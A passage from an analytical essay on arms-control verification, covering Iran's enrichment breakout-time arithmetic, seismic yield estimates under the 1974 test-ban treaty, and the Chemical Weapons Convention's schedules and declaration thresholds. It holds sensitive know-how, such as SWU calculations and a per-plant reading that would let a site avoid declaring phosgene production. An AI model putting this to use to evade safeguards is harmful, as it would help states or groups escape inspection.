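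Starting with enriched uranium makes this much faster, because most of the enrichment work comes at the beginning. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.67 percent enrichment there are only 26, so the plant has already removed most of the unwanted atoms. The table gives the work needed for one SQ at 90 percent from different starting materials, again with 0.3 percent tails.

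| Feed | Uranium needed | Work needed | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural (0.711 percent) | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 13 months |
| 3.67 percent | 740 kg | 1,920 SWU | 4.5 months |
| 20 percent | 127 kg | 510 SWU | 5 weeks |
| 60 percent | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 9 days |

A state that has made reactor fuel at 3.67 percent has therefore done almost two-thirds of the work of making weapons-grade uranium.

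### One target, several limits

Because breakout time depends on several quantities, the negotiators had to limit all of them. *Overview of the Iran Deal*, from Senator Manchin's office, says Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104 and to enrich only with IR-1 centrifuges for ten years. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and cut its stockpile of enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300. Separate terms kept it from producing plutonium.

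The 300-kilogram cap applied to uranium hexafluoride, which is about two-thirds uranium by weight, so Iran could hold about 203 kilograms of uranium at 3.67 percent. Enriching that further would take about 530 SWU and yield 7.6 kilograms of weapons-grade material. Making the other 20.2 kilograms from natural uranium would take another 3,890 SWU. The total is about 4,400 SWU, which would take the permitted machines ten and a half months.

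This is slightly less than the year that the governments announced. Their models were secret, but machine performance alone could explain the gap. Holdren puts the output of the oldest Iranian centrifuges at 0.8 to 1 SWU a year, and at 0.8 the same job takes 13 months. Rearranging the machines to produce weapons-grade uranium would add time.

Relaxing any one of the limits would have defeated the purpose of the others. Doubling the number of centrifuges would have cut breakout time from ten and a half months to about five, and an unlimited stock of gas at 3.67 percent would have cut it to four and a half. If Iran had kept to 300 kilograms of gas but enriched it to 20 percent, it would have needed five weeks. With 5,060 of its newest centrifuges, which Holdren rates at 6 to 10 SWU a year, it would have needed less than two months.

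The common target also let negotiators trade one limit for another. The United States first proposed a limit of 1,500 IR-1s, according to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), an essay critical of the deal. By the arithmetic above, 1,500 machines would need 15 months even with as much 3.67 percent uranium as they could use. Iran was eventually allowed more than three times as many machines but had to give up nearly all its stock of enriched uranium. The US official in the March briefing said that a concession on one limit had "to be offset someplace else".

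These trades work only if everyone counts the same things. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Analysis* notes that uranium in reactor fuel rods did not count towards the 300-kilogram cap on the uranium stock. The limits also expired at different times. According to Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off* (2015), the one-year margin would last until at least 2025, and the breakout time for declared uranium plants would probably shrink after 2030, once that cap ended.

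### What the measure leaves out

Breakout time measures only how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium gas for one bomb. The state would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, and build the rest of the weapon and a way to deliver it. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* estimates that this would take several months or longer, and Holdren cites estimates from a month to a year. The association, an American group that supported the nuclear deal with Iran, also thought it highly improbable that Iran would risk everything on a single untested bomb. Because breakout time leaves out both building the weapon and making material for more bombs, it is shorter than the time a state would need for a usable arsenal.

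There is a good reason, however, to measure only the time needed to make the material. The association notes that a state could hide weapon-building more easily than enrichment. Including weapon-building would bring the measure closer to the feared outcome, but inspectors would be less likely to detect that last stage.

A more damaging objection is that the calculation covers only the plants and material that inspectors know about. American intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to build a bomb at secret sites, which analysts call "sneak-out". Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, noted that Iran had built both its enrichment plants secretly and declared them only after Western intelligence exposed them. It argued that the fixation on breakout distracted from the greater risk of sneak-out. Council for a Livable World, an American arms-control group, said that only North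 Korea had ever broken out to build a bomb.

Defenders of the deal answered that other provisions dealt with secret sites. Officials told reporters on a White House call that inspectors would watch the whole supply chain and would follow uranium from the mines and mills for 25 years. A secret plant would need a source of uranium and centrifuges, and a discrepancy in the accounts could expose it. The one-year figure thus depended on inspections that the formula does not include.

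The last group of objections concerned the inputs. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, thought it "laughable" to assume that Iran would race for a bomb with only 5,060 centrifuges when the deal left it about 14,000 more in storage. Richard Nephew, who had worked on an earlier US factsheet about the talks, replied in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*. He agreed that Iran would try to use the stored centrifuges, but pointed out that Iran had taken a year to install about 5,000 centrifuges and another year to install 6,000 more, so inspectors could hardly miss the effort.

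Nephew's point about speed helps less than his point about detection. If Iran had steadily added 6,000 machines a year, and each had started running as soon as it was installed, breakout time would have fallen from ten and a half months to about seven and a half. The other governments would still have had some warning, but only if inspectors were there to see the machines being installed.

Other critics questioned the assumed performance of the IR-1, because its past record allowed more than one estimate. Nephew considered an average of 1 SWU a year reasonable, arguing that Iran had wanted to build up a large stock quickly and so had no reason to run its machines below their true capacity. Kuperman also suggested that Iran might need less than an SQ. Nephew replied that a state making its first bomb would want to be certain that it worked.

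Breakout time even depends on how much uranium-235 the operators leave in the tails. If they leave 0.4 percent instead of 0.3, they need about 8 tonnes of natural uranium instead of 6, but only 4,730 SWU, which takes a month and a half off the 13 months. A breakout estimate given to the nearest week is therefore more precise than its assumptions allow.

### From a year to a week

Before the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran needed two to three months to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb, according to Brookings. The deal lengthened that time to at least a year. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to abandon its commitments step by step. Friess, Kütt and colleagues report in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* that Iran began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. Its stock of highly enriched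 uranium grew from 123.5 kilograms in February 2024 to 274.8 kilograms a year later.

By November 2024, Iran could have produced its first 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in a week or less, using four groups of advanced centrifuges and part of its stock of 60 percent enriched uranium. This estimate comes from *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. The institute warned that if Iran delayed inspectors' access, the IAEA might not notice this production promptly.

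By then, breakout time had lost much of its use as a warning. A government can respond only after it learns of the breakout, so its time to respond is the breakout time minus the time to detection. Under the IAEA's monthly inspection schedule for this kind of material, a one-year breakout leaves about 11 months to respond, while a one-week breakout can begin and end between two inspections.

A stock of 60 percent uranium also weakens the definition. Holdren writes that a bomb could use such uranium without further enrichment, although the bomb would be heavier or less powerful. About 110 kilograms would be enough for one with a yield of 10 to 15 kilotons. If any uranium usable in a bomb counts, a state with that much has a breakout time of zero, even if it has never made weapons-grade uranium.

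### When inspectors lose access

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Inspections in Iran had previously taken more than 1,000 person-days a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*.

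The agency had a good record of the uranium up to that point. It estimated that on 13 June Iran held 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten SQs if enriched further. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, and the agency estimated the rest partly from the plants' operating records.

The IAEA had lost full knowledge of Iran's centrifuges much earlier. Iran shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops in February 2021 and had the agency's monitoring equipment removed in June 2022. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency could never fully reconstruct how many centrifuges and key components Iran had made since. Inspectors could still count the centrifuges installed at declared plants, but could not rule out others elsewhere.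 For more than three years before the attacks, breakout estimates therefore relied on good measurements of the enriched uranium stock but an incomplete count of centrifuges.

Both figures became uncertain after June 2025. In September, the Institute for Science and International Security judged that the June attacks had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and saw "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the bombed plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). But by February 2026, the IAEA and Western powers believed that most of the 60 percent stock was intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Satellite images also showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of that stock.

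New American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February. In May Holdren wrote that it was "impossible to say" how long Iran would need, because nobody could say publicly how much uranium it could reach or how many centrifuges still worked. In his example, Iran recovers a quarter of its 60 percent stock and has 1 percent of its old centrifuges, with a capacity of 1,000 SWU a year. It could then make enough weapons-grade uranium for three bombs in four and a half months. At that rate, one SQ would take about six and a half weeks. With no working centrifuges, the calculation gives no finite breakout time, however much 60 percent uranium Iran has.

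In its June 2026 report, the IAEA said it could not verify the size of Iran's uranium stock, its centrifuge inventory, or whether Iran had stopped enriching. Inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr power station, most recently in September, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the 2025 attacks began. The IAEA had planned to inspect it the next day, but as of November it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

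The 440.9-kilogram figure remains in use because nobody has a newer one. It may still be roughly right, since stored uranium barely changes over a human lifetime. A count of centrifuges goes out of date much faster, because a state can build more in uninspected workshops. A threshold based on breakout time requires both numbers, so any estimate of that time is only as current as the older one.

Losing access also removed a warning that the deal's defenders had relied on. Nephew argued in 2015 that if Iran ejected the inspectors, other governments would notice quickly and respond at once. But this time the inspectors left because of attacks, and Iran has since refused most inspections, saying that monitoring cannot proceed under the threat of more. Iran could be hiding a breakout, or it could be keeping the location of its surviving material from countries that have bombed it. On 19 November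 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). The agency has asked Iran to consider letting inspectors back gradually.

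## Measuring underground tests against a 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. This limit is a single fixed number, unlike breakout time, which combines several changing quantities. The United States and the Soviet Union also used the same unit, with a kiloton equal to 10¹² calories of energy.

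Yields were hard to measure because neither government had access to the other's test site. Each estimated them from seismic waves that had travelled thousands of kilometres through the Earth. For most of the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. It based the accusations on yield estimates that government panels of seismologists had repeatedly advised it to lower, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988).

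### Why the limit was 150 kilotons

President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev wanted something to sign at their Moscow summit in July 1974, but a treaty on strategic arms was out of reach. Former Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2007) writes in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the delegations were to write the test ban treaty's text and leave the yield limit blank.

Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe how US officials chose which limit to propose. The head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned overnight that the defense secretary insisted on at least 150, and raised the American figure before the Soviets had replied.

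Seismologists outside the testing country could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think Washington most likely chose 150 kilotons because it would disrupt American weapons work the least. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage, because the Soviet Union had a remote Arctic site for very large tests, while such tests in Nevada caused damage in Las Vegas.

The limit did not apply until the end of March 1976, and both sides could test larger warheads until then. Some American tests had yields two to seven times the future limit. In 1987 the director of Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, testified that these tests had let the laboratory certify the warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles. A test slightly above the limit was therefore less useful by 1976 than it would have been two years earlier.

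### From a tremor to a yield

An underground explosion sends out P waves, the compression waves that reach a distant seismometer first. Seismologists measure the largest swing in the first few seconds, divide it by the length of one wave cycle, take the logarithm and correct for distance. The average over many stations is the explosion's magnitude. They then find the yield Y, in kilotons, from a relation of the form

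magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield. The United States used its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

The constant a depends heavily on the ground. The rock deep below Nevada is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold, solid rock that transmits P waves well. An explosion there produces a larger signal than an identical one in Nevada, so the Nevada constants overstate its yield. American seismologists had seen this effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for Longshot, an 80-kiloton American explosion on an Alaskan island.

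For Semipalatinsk, seismologists who pooled years of work arrived at a = 4.45 and b = 0.75. A 150-kiloton test there has a magnitude of

4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(150) = 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 ≈ 6.08

Suppose the same explosion in Nevada would have registered 0.35 units lower. An analyst who ignores the difference in geology mistakes the extra 0.35 for extra yield:

apparent yield = 150 × 10^(0.35 ÷ 0.75) = 150 × 2.93 ≈ 440 kilotons

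Other published constants give similar answers. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) reports b = 0.79 for the Soviet site, which gives an apparent yield of about 420 kilotons. A standard formula for Nevada has a = 3.92 and b = 0.81. Comparing it with the Semipalatinsk formula gives an offset of 0.40 at 150 kilotons and an apparent yield of about 470 kilotons.

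For some years, seismologists could reasonably disagree about the size of the offset. Comparisons of seismic stations in the western and eastern United States suggested values from 0.1 to 0.3, according to *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*. Most seismologists seem to have accepted 0.3 to 0.4 only after Otto Nuttli studied Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust and so miss the hot rock below. In Nevada, P-wave magnitudes were 0.31 units lower than Lg-wave magnitudes. At the Soviet site the two nearly matched, and the results from both sites together implied an offset of about 0.35.

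### Half a correction

When the limit took effect, the US Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for geology. But according to van der Vink and Paine, the panel wanted to be fairly sure it never underestimated a Soviet test, so it recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested.

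The table shows how much this matters, assuming a true offset of 0.35 and b = 0.75.

| Correction applied (magnitude units) | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
| --- | --- |
| None | 440 kt |
| 0.175 | 260 kt |
| 0.30 | 175 kt |
| 0.35 | 150 kt |
| 0.40 | 130 kt |

Even with the right correction, individual estimates scatter around the true yield. Officials described the uncertainty as a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if a country tested 20 devices at exactly 150 kilotons, there would be a 92 percent chance of at least one estimate of 225 kilotons or more. A country that obeyed the treaty but kept testing right up to the limit would almost certainly appear to have broken it eventually.

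### The accusations and the rebuttal

From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Some who believed it was cheating estimated its largest tests at 260 to 800 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection*. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Soviets had nearly doubled their yields within a year of a change in the American estimates.

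Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and his colleague Ines Cifuentes calculated that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons. The government's constants were secret, but outsiders could check such calculations. Evernden and Marsh (1987) pointed out that the United States had published enough Nevada yields for anyone to derive the relation between seismic magnitude and yield there.

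The Office of Technology Assessment sided with the seismologists. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, but the same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. Statisticians at Livermore, which had no obvious reason to excuse the Soviets, also found the pattern consistent with compliance. The rise in Soviet yields had possible innocent explanations, such as a move of larger tests from the Arctic to Kazakhstan. The Soviets had also offered to let Americans calibrate the Kazakh site, which would have exposed any past cheating because the improved correction could be applied to old records.

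This evidence rules out large or regular violations but not small ones. In 1991 Sykes's best estimates still put five tests between 157 and 170 kilotons, and he acknowledged that his method could not reliably detect an excess of 10 percent or less.

Officials also misdescribed the uncertainty. A Pentagon witness told the Senate that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have a yield as high as 300. A 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below. For three such tests in a row, the chance was about 1 in 64,000. A cheater could not count on random error, which was as likely to make a test look bigger as smaller. It could exploit only a systematic error that made its tests look smaller, and the half-size correction made Soviet tests look bigger.

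In 1988 the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that the United States could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. He added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". But the inability to measure yields accurately was not evidence of either violation or compliance.

The treaty's original protocol required each country to give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area, but only after ratification. These data would have improved each side's measurements of the other's tests. The Senate held back ratification partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough, so the exchange did not take place until June 1988.

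### Slight, unintended breaches

The negotiators did plan for tests that exceeded 150 kilotons by accident, since weapon designers cannot predict a new device's yield exactly. The two governments agreed not to treat one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year as violations. Such a breach would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations.

This understanding was not in the treaty. Washington instructed its ambassador, Walter Stoessel, to confirm the terms with the Soviets, and the State Department later published those instructions. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the United States also told the Soviets that it would put the understanding on the public record when the treaty went to the Senate.

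Nobody defined "slight", and the understanding covered errors in predicting a yield but not in measuring one. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested allowing for measurement error as traffic police do when they don't fine a driver whose radar reading is 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone. By that standard, an estimate would have to reach about 180 to 190 kilotons before anyone concluded that a violation was likely.

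A country could also use a tolerance to pass off one or two small deliberate breaches as accidents. The office advised negotiators to choose a limit where slightly larger tests would bring no special military benefit.

### The joint experiment and the 1990 protocol

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic measurements taken from far away with CORRTEX, a method of measuring yield at the test site. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments record how fast it shortens. A bigger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the cable shortens faster. The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. But the method depends on knowing the distances between the bomb and the cable precisely, and an error of one metre can shift the result by about 50 kilotons.

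In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other's scientists measure one of its tests. The two countries had agreed to keep both explosions between 100 and 150 kilotons.

At the August test in Nevada, CORRTEX measured a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit, according to a *Washington Post* report that van der Vink and Paine cite. The US ambassador to the talks said the true yield was clearly below the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers, the kind of instrument the US government considered inadequate, had measured 140 kilotons. The CORRTEX reading was within the method's stated margin of error, but so were most of the Soviet tests that American officials had called likely violations.

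For the September test at Semipalatinsk, the *New York Times* reported on-site results of 115 kilotons from the American team and 122 from the Soviet one. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated 113 from seismic waves alone. The on-site figures come from the press because the governments kept the official ones secret, but they support the seismologists' correction. In a statement on the day of the test, published by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House still called CORRTEX "our preferred method" and said it hoped the Soviet Union would accept its routine use.

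A new protocol in June 1990 allowed both methods. For any test of 50 kilotons or more, each side could take on-site measurements and record the seismic waves at three stations inside the other's territory. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, according to FAS. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier, so the United States never used the protocol to measure a Soviet explosion.

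### How much certainty is enough

Officials had to judge how much certainty the treaty needed, however good the instruments became. In 1974 the Nixon administration accepted seismic estimates accurate to within a factor of two, reasoning that repeated cheating would be detected and that a single undetected test would bring little military gain. In the 1980s the Reagan administration called for a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that many people thought this standard had come from the claimed accuracy of CORRTEX, the favoured instrument, and objected to defining adequate accuracy that way. It expected that seismology could reach the same accuracy once the Soviet test site was calibrated.

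Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials raised doubts about verification to delay a ban on all tests. CORRTEX suited that purpose because it works only on tests the host announces in advance, so it cannot detect secret ones. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote that some colleagues saw these limitations as virtues. Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study. Gaffney's account is stronger evidence of motive because he had been on the other side of the argument.

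An earlier dispute was over how many on-site inspections to allow each year under a ban on all tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three, while Washington wanted seven. Inspections would help check compliance because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy.

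Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose 50 tremors a year look suspicious and one of them is a secret test. If inspectors choose at random, they have a 6 percent chance of finding it with three visits and 14 percent with seven. Seismologists can help inspectors choose better, but seismology cannot determine how high the chance must be to deter cheating, or whether a higher chance is worth four more opportunities for espionage. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

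Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification. Gallagher argues that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions, and politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Politicians can also exploit real uncertainty. For example, a state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

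### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, applies this history to a possible agreement in which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs in advance. He argues that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement". Better analysis, he reasons, reveals more than compliance. A rival might learn from the same records how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a state could mobilise its computers. A monitored state that fears this hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents at home use the doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

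Whether this happens depends on the least data that the monitoring state needs and the most that the monitored state will release. Suppose a monitor needs 40 percent of a data centre's records and the owner would release up to 60 percent, which leaves 20 points of room for agreement. Better analysis then cuts the monitor's need to 20 percent. If the owner, now more worried about secrets, will release only 30 percent, the room shrinks to 10 points. If the owner will release 50 percent, it grows to 30. Daley claims only that the room can shrink and does not estimate either amount.

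The test ban gives Daley's argument mixed support. The most accurate way to measure a yield is to analyse the explosion's radioactive products, which gives a result accurate to within about 10 percent. But this method may require information that reveals how the weapon works, and the United States did not use it routinely on Soviet tests. The American standard for adequate verification also became stricter once a better instrument was available, as one would expect from Daley's argument.

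But a better correction for geology did the most to resolve the dispute, and it required no Soviet secrets. It made the yield estimates more accurate and revealed little else. By 1990 the Soviet Union had also accepted foreign instruments at its test site. Better monitoring seems to help when it improves only the measurement of the quantity a treaty limits. Data centre records contain much more than that, so Daley's concern is more plausible for AI than for nuclear tests.

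His main remedy is to design monitoring systems that release only the evidence of compliance and let the monitored state check what they have released. He calls this "filterability" and concedes that nobody knows whether it would work against a hostile state. The scheme also assumes that both governments want early warning of each other's progress. A government that expects a lead in AI to be decisive has little reason to join.

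Daley also wants rivals to test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden. His model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods for the later ban on all nuclear tests, and he warns that methods for AI must be ready sooner. The Joint Verification Experiment was much faster. The two governments agreed in December 1987 to try CORRTEX at the Soviet site, and nine months later they had measured an explosion in each country.

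## Chemical weapons lists and the clause that backs them

Every nuclear explosion has a yield, so the test ban could apply one number to all of them. Poisons have no comparable unit, and the same chemical can have both peaceful and military uses. Phosgene, for example, can go into plastics or artillery shells. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore combines a general clause with three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Under the clause, whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on what its holder intends to do with it. The schedules determine most of what states have to declare and open to routine inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

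### A ban that depends on purpose

Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical, or any precursor that reacts to form one, is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose. This rule is known as the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not rely on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

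The definition of a toxic chemical is just as broad. It includes any chemical, whatever its origin, that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. The ban therefore covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

Intent is hard to prove, so the drafters made the exemption hold only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Suppose a state has 5 tonnes of a nerve agent and says it needs the agent to test protective suits. Such tests use tiny amounts, so the quantity undermines the explanation even if no document shows the government's intent.

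Chlorine is on none of the schedules, because industry and waterworks use it in enormous amounts, so only this clause can make it a chemical weapon. About a century after the attack at Ypres, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped it on towns. Under the clause, cylinders that a militia keeps for such attacks would be chemical weapons even if they were identical to those a waterworks uses to treat water.

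### What puts a chemical on a schedule

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* specifies that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". They identify chemicals for verification, and states weigh several criteria when they decide which schedule a chemical belongs in.

For Schedule 1, states consider whether anyone has developed or used the chemical as a weapon, whether it closely resembles a listed agent, how toxic it is, whether it is the last precursor before a listed agent, and whether it has little or no peaceful use. Schedule 1 includes sarin, VX, mustard gas and ricin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in large quantities.

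None of these criteria includes a number. The toxicity criteria for the three schedules differ mainly in whether a chemical's properties "would", "could" or "might" enable its use as a weapon. A chemical's schedule also depends heavily on its commercial use. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, but it is on Schedule 3. Manufacturers use it to make foams, coatings, plastics and pharmaceuticals, according to OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024).

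A schedule entry can name a single chemical or a family with a shared core structure and a specified range of side chains, so one entry can cover many chemicals that nobody has ever made. The 2024 edition of the OPCW's handbook indexes 2,236 individual scheduled chemicals, according to *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. The OPCW's scientific advisers have warned officials not to rely only on a chemical's registry number when deciding whether an entry covers it.

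### The quantities that trigger duties

The convention's verification annex sets the quantities. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site and the Federation of American Scientists both provide copies, titled *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

| Category | Examples | Declare above (per year) | Open to routine inspection above (per year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, ricin | Any production, except under 100 g at a research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratory | Every declared facility |
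| Schedule 2: BZ | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | Amiton | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: precursors | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and plastics | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Many pesticides | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals in general | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes in total | 200 tonnes in total |

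The Schedule 2 levels apply to plants that produce, process or consume a chemical, while the Schedule 3 levels apply only to production. A state may hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

The declaration level is 30 tonnes for phosgene and 1 kilogram for BZ, though BZ is not 30,000 times as dangerous. Far less than 30 tonnes of phosgene could kill a great many people, but a level low enough to catch every dangerous batch would also catch a great deal of ordinary manufacturing. BZ's level can be much lower because hardly anyone has a civilian reason to make it.

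The last two rows cover plants that make no scheduled chemicals. The UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016) explains that these plants are relevant because of their "versatile production capabilities", since equipment that makes a pesticide might also make a weapon. Chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine have a lower declaration threshold because these elements occur in many nerve and blister agents. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. The category is hard enough to apply that OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) includes a flowchart for identifying which chemicals belong in it.

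Covering unlisted chemicals gives inspectors more places to visit but doesn't much change what they look for. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, inspectors at these plants aim in particular to verify that no Schedule 1 chemical is present, and they may take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. Such a search could miss a weapon that isn't on the schedules.

### A phosgene plant crosses two levels

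If a company makes 25 tonnes of phosgene a year for plastics and expects to make the same next year, its plant is below the 30-tonne level, so the government does not have to declare the site. The general purpose criterion still applies to the phosgene, which would be a chemical weapon if the company made it for use as a weapon.

The company plans to make 120 tonnes the following year. Planned production counts as well as past production, so the government has to declare the site at least 60 days before that year begins. The declaration gives the owner, the location, the purpose of the phosgene and a production range of 30 to 200 tonnes. Within 90 days after the year ends, the government files a second declaration covering what the plant actually made. Phosgene that the company turns into plastic on the same site still counts, because the convention defines production as the formation of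 a chemical through a reaction.

Two years later the company expands to 260 tonnes, which puts the site in the range of 200 to 1,000 tonnes and opens it to inspection. The OPCW picks sites at random, weighted by geography and what it knows about each site. It gives at least 120 hours' notice, and the visit lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

A visit may be a long time coming. For Schedule 3 sites and sites that make unlisted chemicals, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site gives the yearly maximum for one country as

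inspections = the smaller of 20 and (3 + 5 percent of declared sites)

A country with 100 declared sites can receive at most 3 + 5 = 8 inspections a year. With 1,000 sites the formula gives 53, so the limit of 20 applies. If every site were equally likely to be picked, the plant's yearly chance of inspection would be at most 8 percent in the first country and 2 percent in the second, where 2 percent means an average of one visit every 50 years. Budgets can reduce the numbers further. In March 2026 Britain called on the OPCW to restore its worldwide programme of 241 industry inspections (UK government, *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, 2026).

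The 30-tonne level also applies to each plant, not to the site. Read literally, the annex lets a site with eight plants make 29 tonnes in each, or 232 tonnes in all, without declaring any of them. Few companies would build eight plants to avoid a declaration, but a government that wanted to hide its production might.

### Nerve agents designed outside the lists

Soviet chemists began developing the novichok nerve agents in the 1970s. When diplomats completed the convention in 1992, no chemical family on its schedules included these agents. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) cites Russia's conduct over novichok as an example of how states withhold what they know, or promote treaty wording that excludes a technology they expect to benefit from.

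Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, disclosed its existence in 1992 and published chemical structures for novichok agents in a 2008 memoir, but the schedules did not change. In 2013 the OPCW's scientific advisers wrote that they had too little information to comment on whether novichoks existed.

On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that July after handling a perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain identified the agent as a novichok and blamed Russia, which denied involvement. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification.

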